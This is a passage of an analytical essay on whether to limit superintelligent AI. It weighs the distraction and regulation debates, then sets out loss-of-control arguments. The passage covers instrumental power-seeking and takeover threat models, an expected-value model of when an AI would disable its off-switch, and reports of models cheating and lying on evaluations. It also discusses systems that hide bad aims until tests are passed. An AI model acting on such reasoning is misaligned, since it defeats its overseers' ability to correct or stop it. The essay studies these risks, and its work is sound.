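His criticism still applies to some writing about AI. A seminar on how superintelligent machines should divide up the galaxy would be speculative ethics of the kind he had in mind. So would an argument that relies on a guess presented as a measurement. *At a glance*, a list of Narayanan and Kapoor's essays, includes one from 2024 arguing that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. In their phrase, speculation gets "laundered through pseudo-quantification". The same warning applies to Ord's figures, because his one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years is a judgement, however carefully he made it.

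But people who ignore a risk also rely on an estimate of it, usually an unwritten one. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) points out that risk managers often have nothing better than rough expert judgement. He gives the example of the engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, who had no large trials to draw on. A rough probability is enough to justify discussing a danger, but it is a poor basis for a law with a precise threshold.

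Nordmann's most philosophical objection was that nobody can coherently imagine being a different kind of creature, so nobody can say whether enhanced people would be better off. This may have force against human enhancement, but it hardly affects the debate about limits on AI. To decide whether a machine should govern them, people need only imagine living under its rule as they are now.

### Distraction from present harms

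Critics of the debate about superintelligence have often questioned both the timing and the priorities. In 2009 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, led by Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, reported that its members were generally sceptical about an intelligence explosion, although it thought more research would be useful. In 2015 the AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison works if the problem is remote and would build up slowly and noticeably, as overpopulation on Mars would over generations. It works much less well for a technology that might advance faster than governments can respond.

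This complaint became common in 2023, after the success of ChatGPT. An editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) warned that speculative claims about superintelligence could divert resources from more certain problems and shut important voices out of the policy debate. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) granted that highly capable AI could pose extreme risks but put more urgent harms first, because researchers have limited resources. Britain's House of Lords also said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Its committee still thought catastrophe could not be ruled out and noted the lack of early-warning indicators.

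Price replies to *Nature* that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He takes commercial aviation as a rough standard. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the risk is around one in ten million per flight, and he suggests that a technology able to destroy humanity should be at least as safe. By that standard, critics would need extraordinary confidence to dismiss the subject. But the principle is only a reason to pay attention to a risk. It doesn't determine how much money or parliamentary time the risk should get, which was the concern of the Carnegie Endowment and Brookings.

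Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the distraction argument in premises so that they could test it:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets companies direct public discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to focus their bills on future AI.
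2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the harm AI does today.
3. So it distracts people from the harm AI does today.

For each effect, they asked whether it was real, whether talk of existential risk had caused it, and whether it would take attention from present harms. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation than talk of existential risk. Executives are prominent in the debate, but they have long been so in other industries too, and tobacco and energy companies typically played down the dangers of their products. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models.

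These replies weaken the first premise but don't refute it, because they rest mostly on examples, and nobody knows what lawmakers would have done if they had never heard of superintelligence. One of the authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks. Swoboda and colleagues also accept that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent an existential catastrophe.

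### What experiments show about public attention

The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines, with short introductory texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

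Participants then rated statements about what AI could cause, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter. The doomsday headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause an existential disaster by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment, though they should have fallen if the headlines had distracted people. The rise in the third was smaller and no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

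One result did fit the distraction claim. In the second experiment, people who had read the doomsday headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that was borderline significant after correction. The third experiment asked the same question of a larger sample and found no significant change. Across the groups, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones. The experiments are good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that fear of extinction reduces their concern about bias or jobs.

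The experiments are much weaker evidence about institutions. Reading five headlines in one sitting can't show what years of coverage do, and although a person can become more worried about two things at once, a government has limited money to divide between them. A committee that holds hearings on superintelligence has fewer days left for automated benefit decisions, even if every member cares about both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as human, also concludes that the experiments count against distraction in individuals but leave open the effects on agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention. To find out, researchers would have to follow grants, staff and legislation over several years and estimate what would have happened otherwise.

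There is also some evidence that superintelligence attracts less public interest than other concerns about AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) showed 1,063 Americans 18 messages about AI in October 2025, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, choosing the most and least compelling of four messages. Messages about jobs did best overall and those about children also did well, while those about existential risk came last. Existential risk did best among people aged 18 to 24, but it still ranked only fourth.

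This method ranks messages against one another, so it does not show that people were indifferent to extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues also work for organisations that want to mobilise the public about AI, and they recommend campaigning on jobs and children to create demand for regulation. Such campaigns may well produce rules about chatbots and employment, but they would not settle whether anyone should build a superintelligence, because a voter who wants to protect children from chatbots has not expressed a view on that.

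The low ranking makes talk of extinction less likely to distract the public, but it doesn't make it less likely to distract officials. As Trippenbach and colleagues note, elites and institutions largely determine policy on issues the public gives low priority. If superintelligence displaces other concerns anywhere, it will probably do so in ministries, foundations and universities, which neither survey studied. This is a reason to keep funding for the debate proportionate. A few commissions and research posts would take little from work on present harms, and some topics, such as who controls powerful AI companies, matter to both. University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* quotes Gilardi as saying that public debate should not be "either-or".

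### Rules written before anyone understands the technology

Even a well-informed public debate could end in a bad law. Legislators who write rules for a machine that doesn't exist may picture it wrongly, and their rules may stay in force after the mistake is known. This is one half of Collingridge's dilemma, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have developed the argument most fully for AI.

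Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) accepts that AI may transform society as electricity did. "Normal" means that the transformation will take decades, because people must turn new methods into products and then reorganise their work around them. Electric generators brought factories few gains in productivity for nearly 40 years, until owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. On this view, societies have time to correct their mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures to control a superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be normal, because the real problems would then be familiar ones such as inequality.

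They also had some doubts about the value of discussing the question early. They compared the present to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. Because they don't expect a sudden leap in AI's capabilities, they saw no need to look beyond the next stage. That is a sound reason not to design institutions for the twenty-second century, but it shouldn't persuade someone who thinks a sudden leap is possible.

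*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) extends the argument. It calls an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts activity because of anticipated harm, burdens people not directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal democratic process. The more of these features an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs.

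Past US attempts to restrict software and online information show how such rules can go wrong. The government once tried to keep encryption software from criminals and foreigners. It restricted exports, proposed a back door into private communications and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, a Senate bill would at first have made it a crime to post any description of bomb-making online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

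These cases are good evidence against hasty rules, but they also show the value of debating rules before passing them. In the bomb-making case, a broad first draft became a narrow law. Both cases involved information that was already circulating and had many harmless uses. A law against building a superintelligence would apply to a few very large projects, at least while building one takes enormous computing power, and would leave existing AI products alone.

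Kapoor and Narayanan would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. This includes rewards for reporting flaws and better security for hospitals and schools against cyberattacks, and screening orders for synthetic DNA against biological attacks. Such measures help whether or not AI is the cause, and a government can start on them without first settling any question about superintelligence. But they deal mainly with people who misuse AI as a tool, and they do not address the objection some people have to being ruled by a machine, even a safe one.

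By their own criteria, a limit that a legislature adopts after long public argument is less extraordinary than an emergency order. It would still be precautionary, but it would not bypass the democratic process. They warn that events may force unprepared policymakers into more burdensome and less effective measures. The same reasoning supports debating superintelligence early, since a government that has never discussed it will have only emergency powers when it has to act.

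Their position on superintelligence has also become more conditional. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July lecture to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) said their framework is correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for instance through recursive self-improvement. He took that possibility seriously but was not very worried about it, and he did not think any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In an interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, he called existential threats valid concerns and said he was glad that people were researching them. He therefore objects to drastic rules but not to discussing the threats.

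AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will enter a loop of recursive self-improvement within two to ten years and become capable enough to make Narayanan and Kapoor's estimates of what it can't do irrelevant. In the two groups' joint essay for Asterisk in November 2025, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, the AI Futures Project expects continuous progress that speeds up sharply around the time AI automates AI research. That makes the dispute partly testable. METR's investigation at Anthropic found that AI was already speeding up research there but was not yet doing the most important work on its own, which is compatible with either forecast.

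Ignorance about AI is therefore a good reason to avoid detailed, permanent rules, especially ones that name a particular method or measure. It is also a reason to find out more, which Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make a priority. But *Radical Optionality* points out that delay carries its own risks. A legislature can allow for its ignorance by giving a limit an expiry date, or by requiring companies to report on their progress before it imposes any limits. People can still ask now whether a superintelligence would be acceptable at all.

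### Too late to choose

Other critics think the debate has come too late. They argue that companies are already building the technology, the methods are public, and nothing a parliament or a philosopher decides now will stop it. Anyone who thought in 2015 that it was too early to debate the subject, and thinks in 2026 that it is too late, should be able to say when the right time was.

The fatalistic form of this complaint takes the slide from "if" to "then" to its extreme by treating a possible future as one that nobody can refuse. Two of the best-known critiques of futuristic thinking also count against this fatalism. Nordmann criticised a *Guardian* article on human enhancement, headlined as a race with no stop button, for describing technology as an "irresistible force of nature". He pointed out that new technologies depend on what societies fund and what people adopt. Narayanan and Kapoor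 reject the same determinism, and Narayanan told Mounk that people have a lot of collective agency in shaping how AI changes their lives.

A more practical version of this argument has better evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that nuclear treaties could rely on a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium, while the main techniques for building AI are widely known. Rival states can match the most advanced systems within months, and models that anyone can download are not far behind. Rules to stop dangerous abilities from spreading might therefore delay the spread by a few months at most. If they are right, it is too late to keep today's capabilities in a few hands.

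But this is evidence about how quickly others catch up once someone has built a system. It doesn't show that someone must build the next one. A limit on superintelligence would apply to a system that nobody has built yet. Whether rivals would make such restraint futile is a separate question that depends on what they would gain by going ahead.

A decision can also come too late if people wait until the machine exists. Some critics of existential-risk arguments worry less about this because they expect many chances to intervene. The psychologist Steven Pinker's advice on a computer that could destroy humanity was "don't build one". Others have argued that a superintelligence would depend on people for power and chips until machines ran the whole economy, or that people would notice the danger and switch the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues reply that these later chances are unreliable,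 because a system that surpasses people at planning and persuasion might get resources without their help. If so, the decision whether to build a superintelligence, which is still open, matters more than all the later ones.

How much time remains is uncertain, but forecasts and precedents give some idea. Britain took eight years to go from the first meeting of Mary Warnock's committee to a law on embryo research. If a similar process began now, it would end in 2034, four years before Ord's median date for transformative AI. That could still be too late, since Ord gives about a one-in-five chance that such AI will arrive within five years, and the law would take eight. This risk is a reason to move faster than Britain did in the 1980s, but the chance of finishing in time is too high to justify giving up.

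## The argument from loss of human control

The most common argument for a limit on AI is that people could lose control of a superintelligence and have no way to regain it. Step by step, it runs:

1. A superintelligence could pursue aims of its own that conflict with human aims.
2. Nobody knows how to make its aims reliably good.
3. Once it existed, people could not correct its aims or stop it.
4. Nobody should take an irreversible risk with everyone's future while waiting is still possible.
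5. So nobody should build a superintelligence, at least for now.

The first three steps are factual claims from different writers. The fourth, which advocates often leave out, is a moral claim, and its strength depends partly on the benefits people would give up by waiting. The worry about correction goes back to Good's condition that the first ultraintelligent machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it. This condition is nearly circular, because people could trust the machine's advice only if it were already honest with them.

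### Intelligence without good aims

The claim that a superintelligence could have aims hostile to people usually rests on the orthogonality thesis. Bostrom (2012) stated the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*: almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. His examples include a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, and one that calculates digits of pi forever. He thought it would be easier to build a machine with a simple goal like these than one with human values.

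Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. He allowed exceptions for very simple minds, which may lack the memory for complicated goals, and for minds that urgently want to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

The oldest objection comes from Immanuel Kant's view that the moral law binds all rational beings simply because they are rational. If Kant was right, a machine that reasoned far better than people might also behave far better. Bostrom pointed to David Hume's opposing view that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire, so a machine could know what was right and have no desire to do it. But his argument did not depend on Hume's view. Even if there are moral facts that move everyone who fully grasps them, he argued, a machine could be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to grasp them.

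He borrowed an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about all his future pain except pain on Tuesdays. The man may well be irrational, but he could still plan very skilfully to have all his operations on a Tuesday.

This shows that a superintelligence could have terrible aims, but not how likely that is. A Kantian who wants to rely on the machine's good character needs a much stronger claim, that skill at planning can never exceed moral understanding. Some people already seem to be counterexamples. The physicist Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, mentions high-functioning psychopaths, who know how others expect them to behave and can do so when it suits them. Better morals would not guarantee human control either, since a machine with excellent judgement might overrule people whenever they were wrong.

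### Power as a means to other ends

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal. This is why even a machine whose only goal is to count sand might cause harm. It will count less sand if someone switches it off or gives it a different goal, so it has a reason to resist both, even if it places no value on its own existence. Aguirre (2024), in *Close the Gates*, compares this to corporations that pursue only profit but acquire political power to weaken the rules that constrain them.

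A reply to the campaigner Andrea Miotti, published by Persuasion in 2026, rejects the idea that AI systems will spontaneously develop their own goals and decide to exterminate humanity. Bostrom's argument doesn't need spontaneous goals, because a goal that people gave the machine, such as reducing pollution, would be enough if people were in the way of achieving it.

A better objection is that a reason to seek power can be outweighed. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) models an economy in which the strong take resources from the weak. Its conditions for a person to lose everything by switching on an AI include that the AI is stronger than that person and that it wants more than everyone no stronger than that person has combined. An AI with a modest aim would not meet the second condition. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* assumes that a rational AI would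 attempt a takeover only if it saw a realistic chance of success. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* draws on evolutionary biology and game theory to argue that agents with power over one another often settle into arrangements other than conquest.

These points make a takeover less than certain, but the argument for a limit requires only a serious risk of one. The argument that an AI would settle peacefully with people is also weakest for a superintelligence. Rivals tend to compromise when each can hurt or help the other, but a machine that could run its own power stations and factories might need nothing from people.

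### Whether research or testing will be enough

Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Aguirre argues that training can change what a system says and does, but that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make it reliably care about what people care about. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued in Persuasion in June 2026 that engineers grow AI systems out of data instead of writing them line by line, and that the systems' abilities are improving much faster than anyone's understanding of them. Miotti cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that researchers understand perhaps three percent of what happens inside a model.

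The most prominent recent warning came from Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method that made chatbots usable and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In a November 2026 lecture in Toronto, reproduced in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Wiblin, 2026), he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and that a US president who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person facing the US military.

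Christiano put the chance of a takeover at about even if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped it was much lower in practice, because they won't, but he still considered the risk exceptionally high. He also said that any such number is a subjective opinion. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three. By "high risk" he therefore probably did not mean "more likely than not", but a 15 percent chance of losing control of the world is more than enough to support the argument.

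Evidence as well as intuition supports his concern. Evaluations in 2026 showed that models increasingly cheat and lie to get high scores, and that penalties sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly.

Optimists reply that researchers will find a solution before it matters. According to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*, Christiano expects training on human feedback to break down at some point and thinks it unclear which alternative will work, or when. He puts his research group's chance of success closer to 10 percent than to 50. The whole field has better odds than any one group. If five independent approaches each had a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent. But the approaches probably share some weaknesses, and people would still have to recognise which one had worked.

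AI companies hope that each generation of AI will help align the next. Aguirre objects with an analogy in which a fern charms a first-grader into looking after it. The child writes instructions for a second-grader, who writes some for a third-grader, and so on up to the chief executive of General Motors. Every handover might seem to go well, yet the company would serve the fern only as far as the people at the top happened to care about ferns. The analogy assumes that the intention to look after the fern fades with successive handovers. That intention might survive if each generation could check the next and report honestly, but nobody yet knows how to guarantee that honesty.

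The reply to Miotti argues instead for gradual testing, in which independent experts would test and approve the more powerful systems, as governments do with aircraft and nuclear plants. Testing has made many technologies safe because engineers could see the failures and survive them. AI poses an unusual difficulty because a system with bad aims might wait to act on them until it had a realistic chance of success. A weaker version could then pass every test, and its good record would reveal little about a stronger successor. Tests are still well worth running because they can catch less patient or less cunning systems, but they cannot yet replace knowledge of a system's aims.

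### Why correction might fail

Aguirre gives several reasons to expect people to lose control even if alignment research goes well. One is that a machine cannot always obey and always do good, because people will sometimes order it to do harm. Some chatbots already refuse to explain how to make poison. People may be glad of such refusals, but a powerful machine that refuses orders for everyone's good is not under their control.

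Another reason is speed. Aguirre imagines a chief executive whose whole staff works a hundred times as fast as he does. During one of his eight-hour days, each employee does 800 hours of work, or about five months' worth. He can't follow their work, but their advice keeps turning out to be good, so before long he approves whatever they propose. Aguirre supports this with Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from the study of control systems. Roughly, a controller must be able to adjust as many things as can vary in the system it controls.

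The executive's position is bad but not hopeless. Shareholders control companies whose daily work they don't understand, and loyal employees could stop and wait for a decision. Waiting would put the company at a disadvantage if a rival didn't wait, so much of the danger comes from competition rather than the difference in speed. Ashby's law also proves less than it seems to. A thermostat keeps a room warm without tracking every molecule of air because it has to control only the temperature, and people who wanted to be able to stop a machine would likewise need only one working switch.

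Whether the switch would work depends on the machine's aims. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* describes a model in which an AI lets a person keep the off-switch, because it wants what the person wants and the person may know something it doesn't. Suppose the AI thinks its plan has an 80 percent chance of a benefit worth 10 and a 20 percent chance of a loss of 20. If it acts at once, the expected value is

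0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4

If a well-informed person can veto the plan when it is bad, the value rises to 8, so the AI prefers to leave the switch alone. But if the person would mistakenly veto more than half of the good plans, the value falls below 4, and the AI would do better by its own standards to disable the switch. An AI certain of its plan would gain nothing from the veto. This reason to defer weakens as the machine becomes more capable relative to its overseer, and a machine with different aims would not have it at all.

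For his last reason, Aguirre supposes that everything works and one country has an obedient superintelligence. That country's rivals would face permanent subordination and might attack before the superintelligence was ready. This danger is serious, but it comes from successful control, so it belongs to a different argument.

### From danger to a ceiling

Long before the current debate, Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, concluded that people should stop developing some technologies. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) worried about robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, which builds things at the scale of molecules. Products of all three might copy themselves, and small groups might be able to make them with knowledge alone. He rejected defensive technologies. A shield of tiny machines that hunted down dangerous ones, for example, might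 malfunction and attack the living world, as a faulty immune system attacks the body. The only realistic choice he saw was "relinquishment", which meant giving up the most dangerous technologies and some of the research that leads to them.

Joy's model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries. The weapons would take enormous effort to create, but others could then copy them easily, so the United States would be safer if it never developed them. The same reasoning applies to a superintelligence that could escape or that rivals could steal. Joy acknowledged that the new technologies differed from biological weapons because companies were pursuing them for profit. Inspectors would therefore need access to private businesses on an unprecedented scale.

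Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, answered that these developments were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight instead of a ban. *Not By Reason Alone* (2000), in MIT Technology Review, called it arrogant to suppose that human logic could foresee the effects of such research. But if people can't foresee the effects, they can't be confident that the research is safe. The criticism is stronger against the breadth of Joy's proposal, because banning whole areas of knowledge would also stop work with benefits nobody could foresee.

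Aguirre proposes a much narrower limit. He would keep today's AI and specialised systems that excel at one kind of task, but would stop developers from training general systems that outperform nearly everyone at a wide range of intellectual work. He would do this partly through a legal cap on computation. He thinks people can get nearly all the benefits they really want from AI without these general systems. He writes "Not now, perhaps not ever", which leaves open whether the limit is temporary.

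The campaigner Miotti wants governments to prohibit superintelligence worldwide and leave other AI alone. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, a September 2026 article, Miotti argued that slowing down would do nothing about the danger. Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to brake when it matters most. The disagreement comes down to what would happen in the extra time. Every year of delay makes the eventual machine safer if alignment research can catch up, but delay only postpones the disaster if it can't, or if companies spend the time making their systems more capable.

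### What a fast explosion adds

The argument does not assume rapid progress, but an intelligence explosion would strengthen it, mainly by leaving less time to learn from mistakes. Suppose researchers need a year to understand a serious failure and correct the method that caused it. They can use the corrected method on the next generation of AI if a new one appears every year, but if ten appear every year, nine more will arrive before the correction is ready, and any of them may be the first that people cannot switch off.

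AI could also speed up safety research, so the gap may grow more slowly than this example suggests. But Christiano predicts that large parts of AI development will soon be extremely hard for people to follow, which would leave them relying on AI systems to check other AI systems. A fast intelligence explosion would therefore make people depend on AI systems being honest before they had learned how to ensure that they are.

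The argument can also work without an intelligence explosion, or even without superintelligence. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) finds that people can lose some control to AI far below that level, and that such losses have been possible for a long time. Its definition includes cases much milder than the end of human rule, so the finding alone does not justify a ceiling on AI capabilities. Large numbers of AI systems could make the problem much worse. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), Christiano thinks that in four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything. Even if each were only as capable as an ordinary professional, they could outnumber the human workers in most fields.

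Joy quoted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, on how people might come to depend on such machines. Joy considered Kaczynski's crimes insane but saw some merit in the reasoning. In Kaczynski's scenario, people lose control without any machine seizing power. They let machines make more of their decisions because the machines decide better. Eventually the systems that keep society running become too complex for people to manage, and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide".

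In this slower version, people could correct or delete any single agent, but not remove all of them at once from a country whose hospitals, banks and army depended on them. The argument therefore supports limiting how many agents people rely on and what those agents may decide, more than it supports limiting their intelligence. It is also less urgent, because governments would have years to notice the dependence and keep enough trained people to cope without the agents. Aguirre grants that AI at the level of human experts might be manageable, since societies already manage many clever people with their own aims, but he doubts that AI would stay at that level.

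### Is control impossible in principle?

The premise that nobody knows how to make a superintelligence's aims good is about what people know now, so it supports only a limit that could be lifted if people learned how. Aguirre's later paper, *Why the superintelligent AI agents we are racing to create would absorb*, suggests what a test for lifting that limit might include. People would have to be able to understand the system, change its goals, set bounds on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency.

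If nobody could ever pass such a test, a conditional limit would in practice be permanent. Roman Yampolskiy argues for roughly that conclusion. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he points out that nobody has formally established that people can control advanced AI, and he collects evidence from several fields that they can't do so fully. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) makes the stronger claim that less intelligent agents can't permanently control more intelligent ones.

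Keeping control permanently would require a very low failure rate. If control had a 1 percent chance of failing each year, the chance of at least one failure in a century would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. A safeguard that would be excellent for a factory could be inadequate for a machine if a single escape could end human control. Nobody has proved that permanent control is possible, but neither that nor this calculation shows that no design could achieve a low enough failure rate.

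A real proof does exist, though it covers less than its title suggests. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, started from Alan Turing's result that no program can work out, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose there were a perfect harm checker, a program that could always work out whether running any given program would harm people.
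2. Take any program T, and write a new program that first runs T in isolation and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
3. The new program harms people exactly when T stops.
4. The harm checker could therefore work out whether T stops, for any T whatever. Turing proved that no program can do this, so a perfect harm checker cannot exist.

The reasoning is correct, but it doesn't depend on the program being intelligent. It also rules out a perfect harm checker for ordinary software, and as Alfonseca and colleagues observe, people run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety. The reasoning applies only to a checker that gives the right answer about every possible program. Engineers could instead prove that one particular design is safe and refuse to run anything they can't verify. They would reject many harmless programs, which the paper's definition of containment doesn't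 allow, but a cautious government would accept that.

Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated part of this reply. Engineers already verify restricted kinds of programs, such as those that schedule trains, but a useful superintelligence would take the whole state of the world as its input, which is far more than these techniques can handle. The difficulty is formidable, especially since nobody can define "harm" precisely enough to prove anything about it, but it is now a practical difficulty rather than a mathematical impossibility.

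Some formal work supports the other side. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, defined a condition called shutdown instructability and proved that an AI system that meets it will shut down when it should, preserve human autonomy and avoid harming its user. Building a superintelligence that meets the condition is much harder than proving what would follow if one did. Still, their result is hard to reconcile with the view that the idea of controlling such a machine is incoherent.

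Even Aguirre does not claim that controlling superintelligence is impossible. He writes that its uncontrollability "approaches a mathematical fact", and explains in a note that the formal results are less thorough than those of pure mathematics. He hopes that a system carefully built by entirely different methods might have provable safety properties. His later paper also allows that a path to controlled superintelligence might exist in theory, though companies would have to reverse nearly all their current priorities to take it.

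There is therefore little reason to think that controlling a superintelligence is impossible in principle, but a strong case that nobody can do it today. This supports a limit that could last a long time but would have to end if someone met the conditions for lifting it.

Even if control were proved impossible, these premises alone would not justify a permanent ban, because researchers might learn to build a machine that no one could control but whose aims were reliably good. Anyone who still opposed building that machine would need a reason other than the danger.

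## Reasons for limits that would hold even for a safe machine

Suppose someone builds a superintelligence that reliably does what people ask, explains itself truthfully and switches off when told to. Loss of human control would then be no reason to forbid it, but people could still object to some of its uses or to who had decided to build it. At least four objections remain, though most of them support limits narrower than a ban on superintelligence.

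### Tasks that computers ought not to do

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that people ought not to give computers certain tasks, even if computers can do them. In the 1960s he had written ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning a user's statements into questions. People confided in it even when they knew how simple it was, and some psychiatrists hoped such programs would one day treat patients. This appalled Weizenbaum. He thought therapy depends on one person respecting and understanding another, so a program should not be used as a therapist even if it said everything a good therapist would say.

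Weizenbaum also thought that a computer should not judge people in court, even if it knew everything a judge knows. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had asked him what judges know that nobody could tell a computer, which Weizenbaum considered the wrong question for this reason.

Some of his reasons would not apply to a safe superintelligence. He wrote that nobody yet knew how to make computers wise, so nobody should yet give them work that requires wisdom. A wise machine would end that limit. But he also thought a computer's intelligence would always be alien to human concerns, because a computer has not lived a human life. Better engineering would not remove that reason, though it is harder to justify, because a person on trial might well prefer a consistent machine judge, however alien, to a human one who is tired or prejudiced.

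A broader objection is that people already rely on institutions they do not understand. Few patients could check how a regulator approved their medicine, and few borrowers could explain how a central bank sets interest rates. If a decision were illegitimate whenever the people affected could not follow it, most of modern government would be illegitimate too. Weizenbaum's defenders therefore have to identify some other difference between a central bank and a machine.

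One reason for limits comes from the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, which holds that only a human being is truly a moral agent, who decides freely and accepts the consequences. A central banker can resign in disgrace and a corrupt official can go to prison, but it is unclear what it would mean for a machine to answer for a mistake. The note therefore says that people should keep ultimate responsibility for decisions made with AI, and that those who use AI to carry out a task are accountable for the power they have delegated.

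This rule permits a great deal of delegation. A minister could let a superintelligence set tax rates, provided the minister took responsibility for the result. The rule becomes hard to satisfy when the person who signs can no longer judge what they are signing. A magistrate who approves 400 machine-written sentencing decisions in an eight-hour day has a little over a minute for each, and is responsible for them only formally. Pope Francis wanted an absolute rule for one task, telling G7 leaders in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life.

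Human dignity is a much stronger reason to restrict what machines may do to people than to restrict how intelligent they may become. According to the Vatican, a person's worth does not depend on skills or achievements, and an unconscious patient has as much of it as anyone else. Pope Leo XIV's first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, followed in May 2026. *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI*, from the US bishops' conference, reports the conviction that human beings always transcend their achievements and "any possible technical simulation". If human worth never depended on being the most capable, a machine that surpasses everyone does not reduce it.

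### Mathematics as a test case

In September 2026 mathematicians had something close to a trial of the obedient machine. OpenAI announced on 8 September that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow and one of the seven most important open problems on a list drawn up in 2000. The AI did what the company asked, and nobody lost control of anything. Three days later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest prize in mathematics, objected in a declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). Their argument runs roughly as follows:

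1. The primary goal of mathematics is understanding.
2. Solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for that goal.
3. The proxy used to work, because solving a famous problem took new insights, which other mathematicians then studied, simplified and taught.
4. AI can now produce solutions without anyone going through that process.
5. So a race to solve problems no longer serves the goal, and it may damage the community that pursues it.

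Hindustan Times' *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods* notes that OpenAI's paper was 166 pages long but contained little of the explanation that mathematicians usually provide. Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the signatories, said such results were like being airdropped onto the summit of Mount Everest, which is very different from climbing it.

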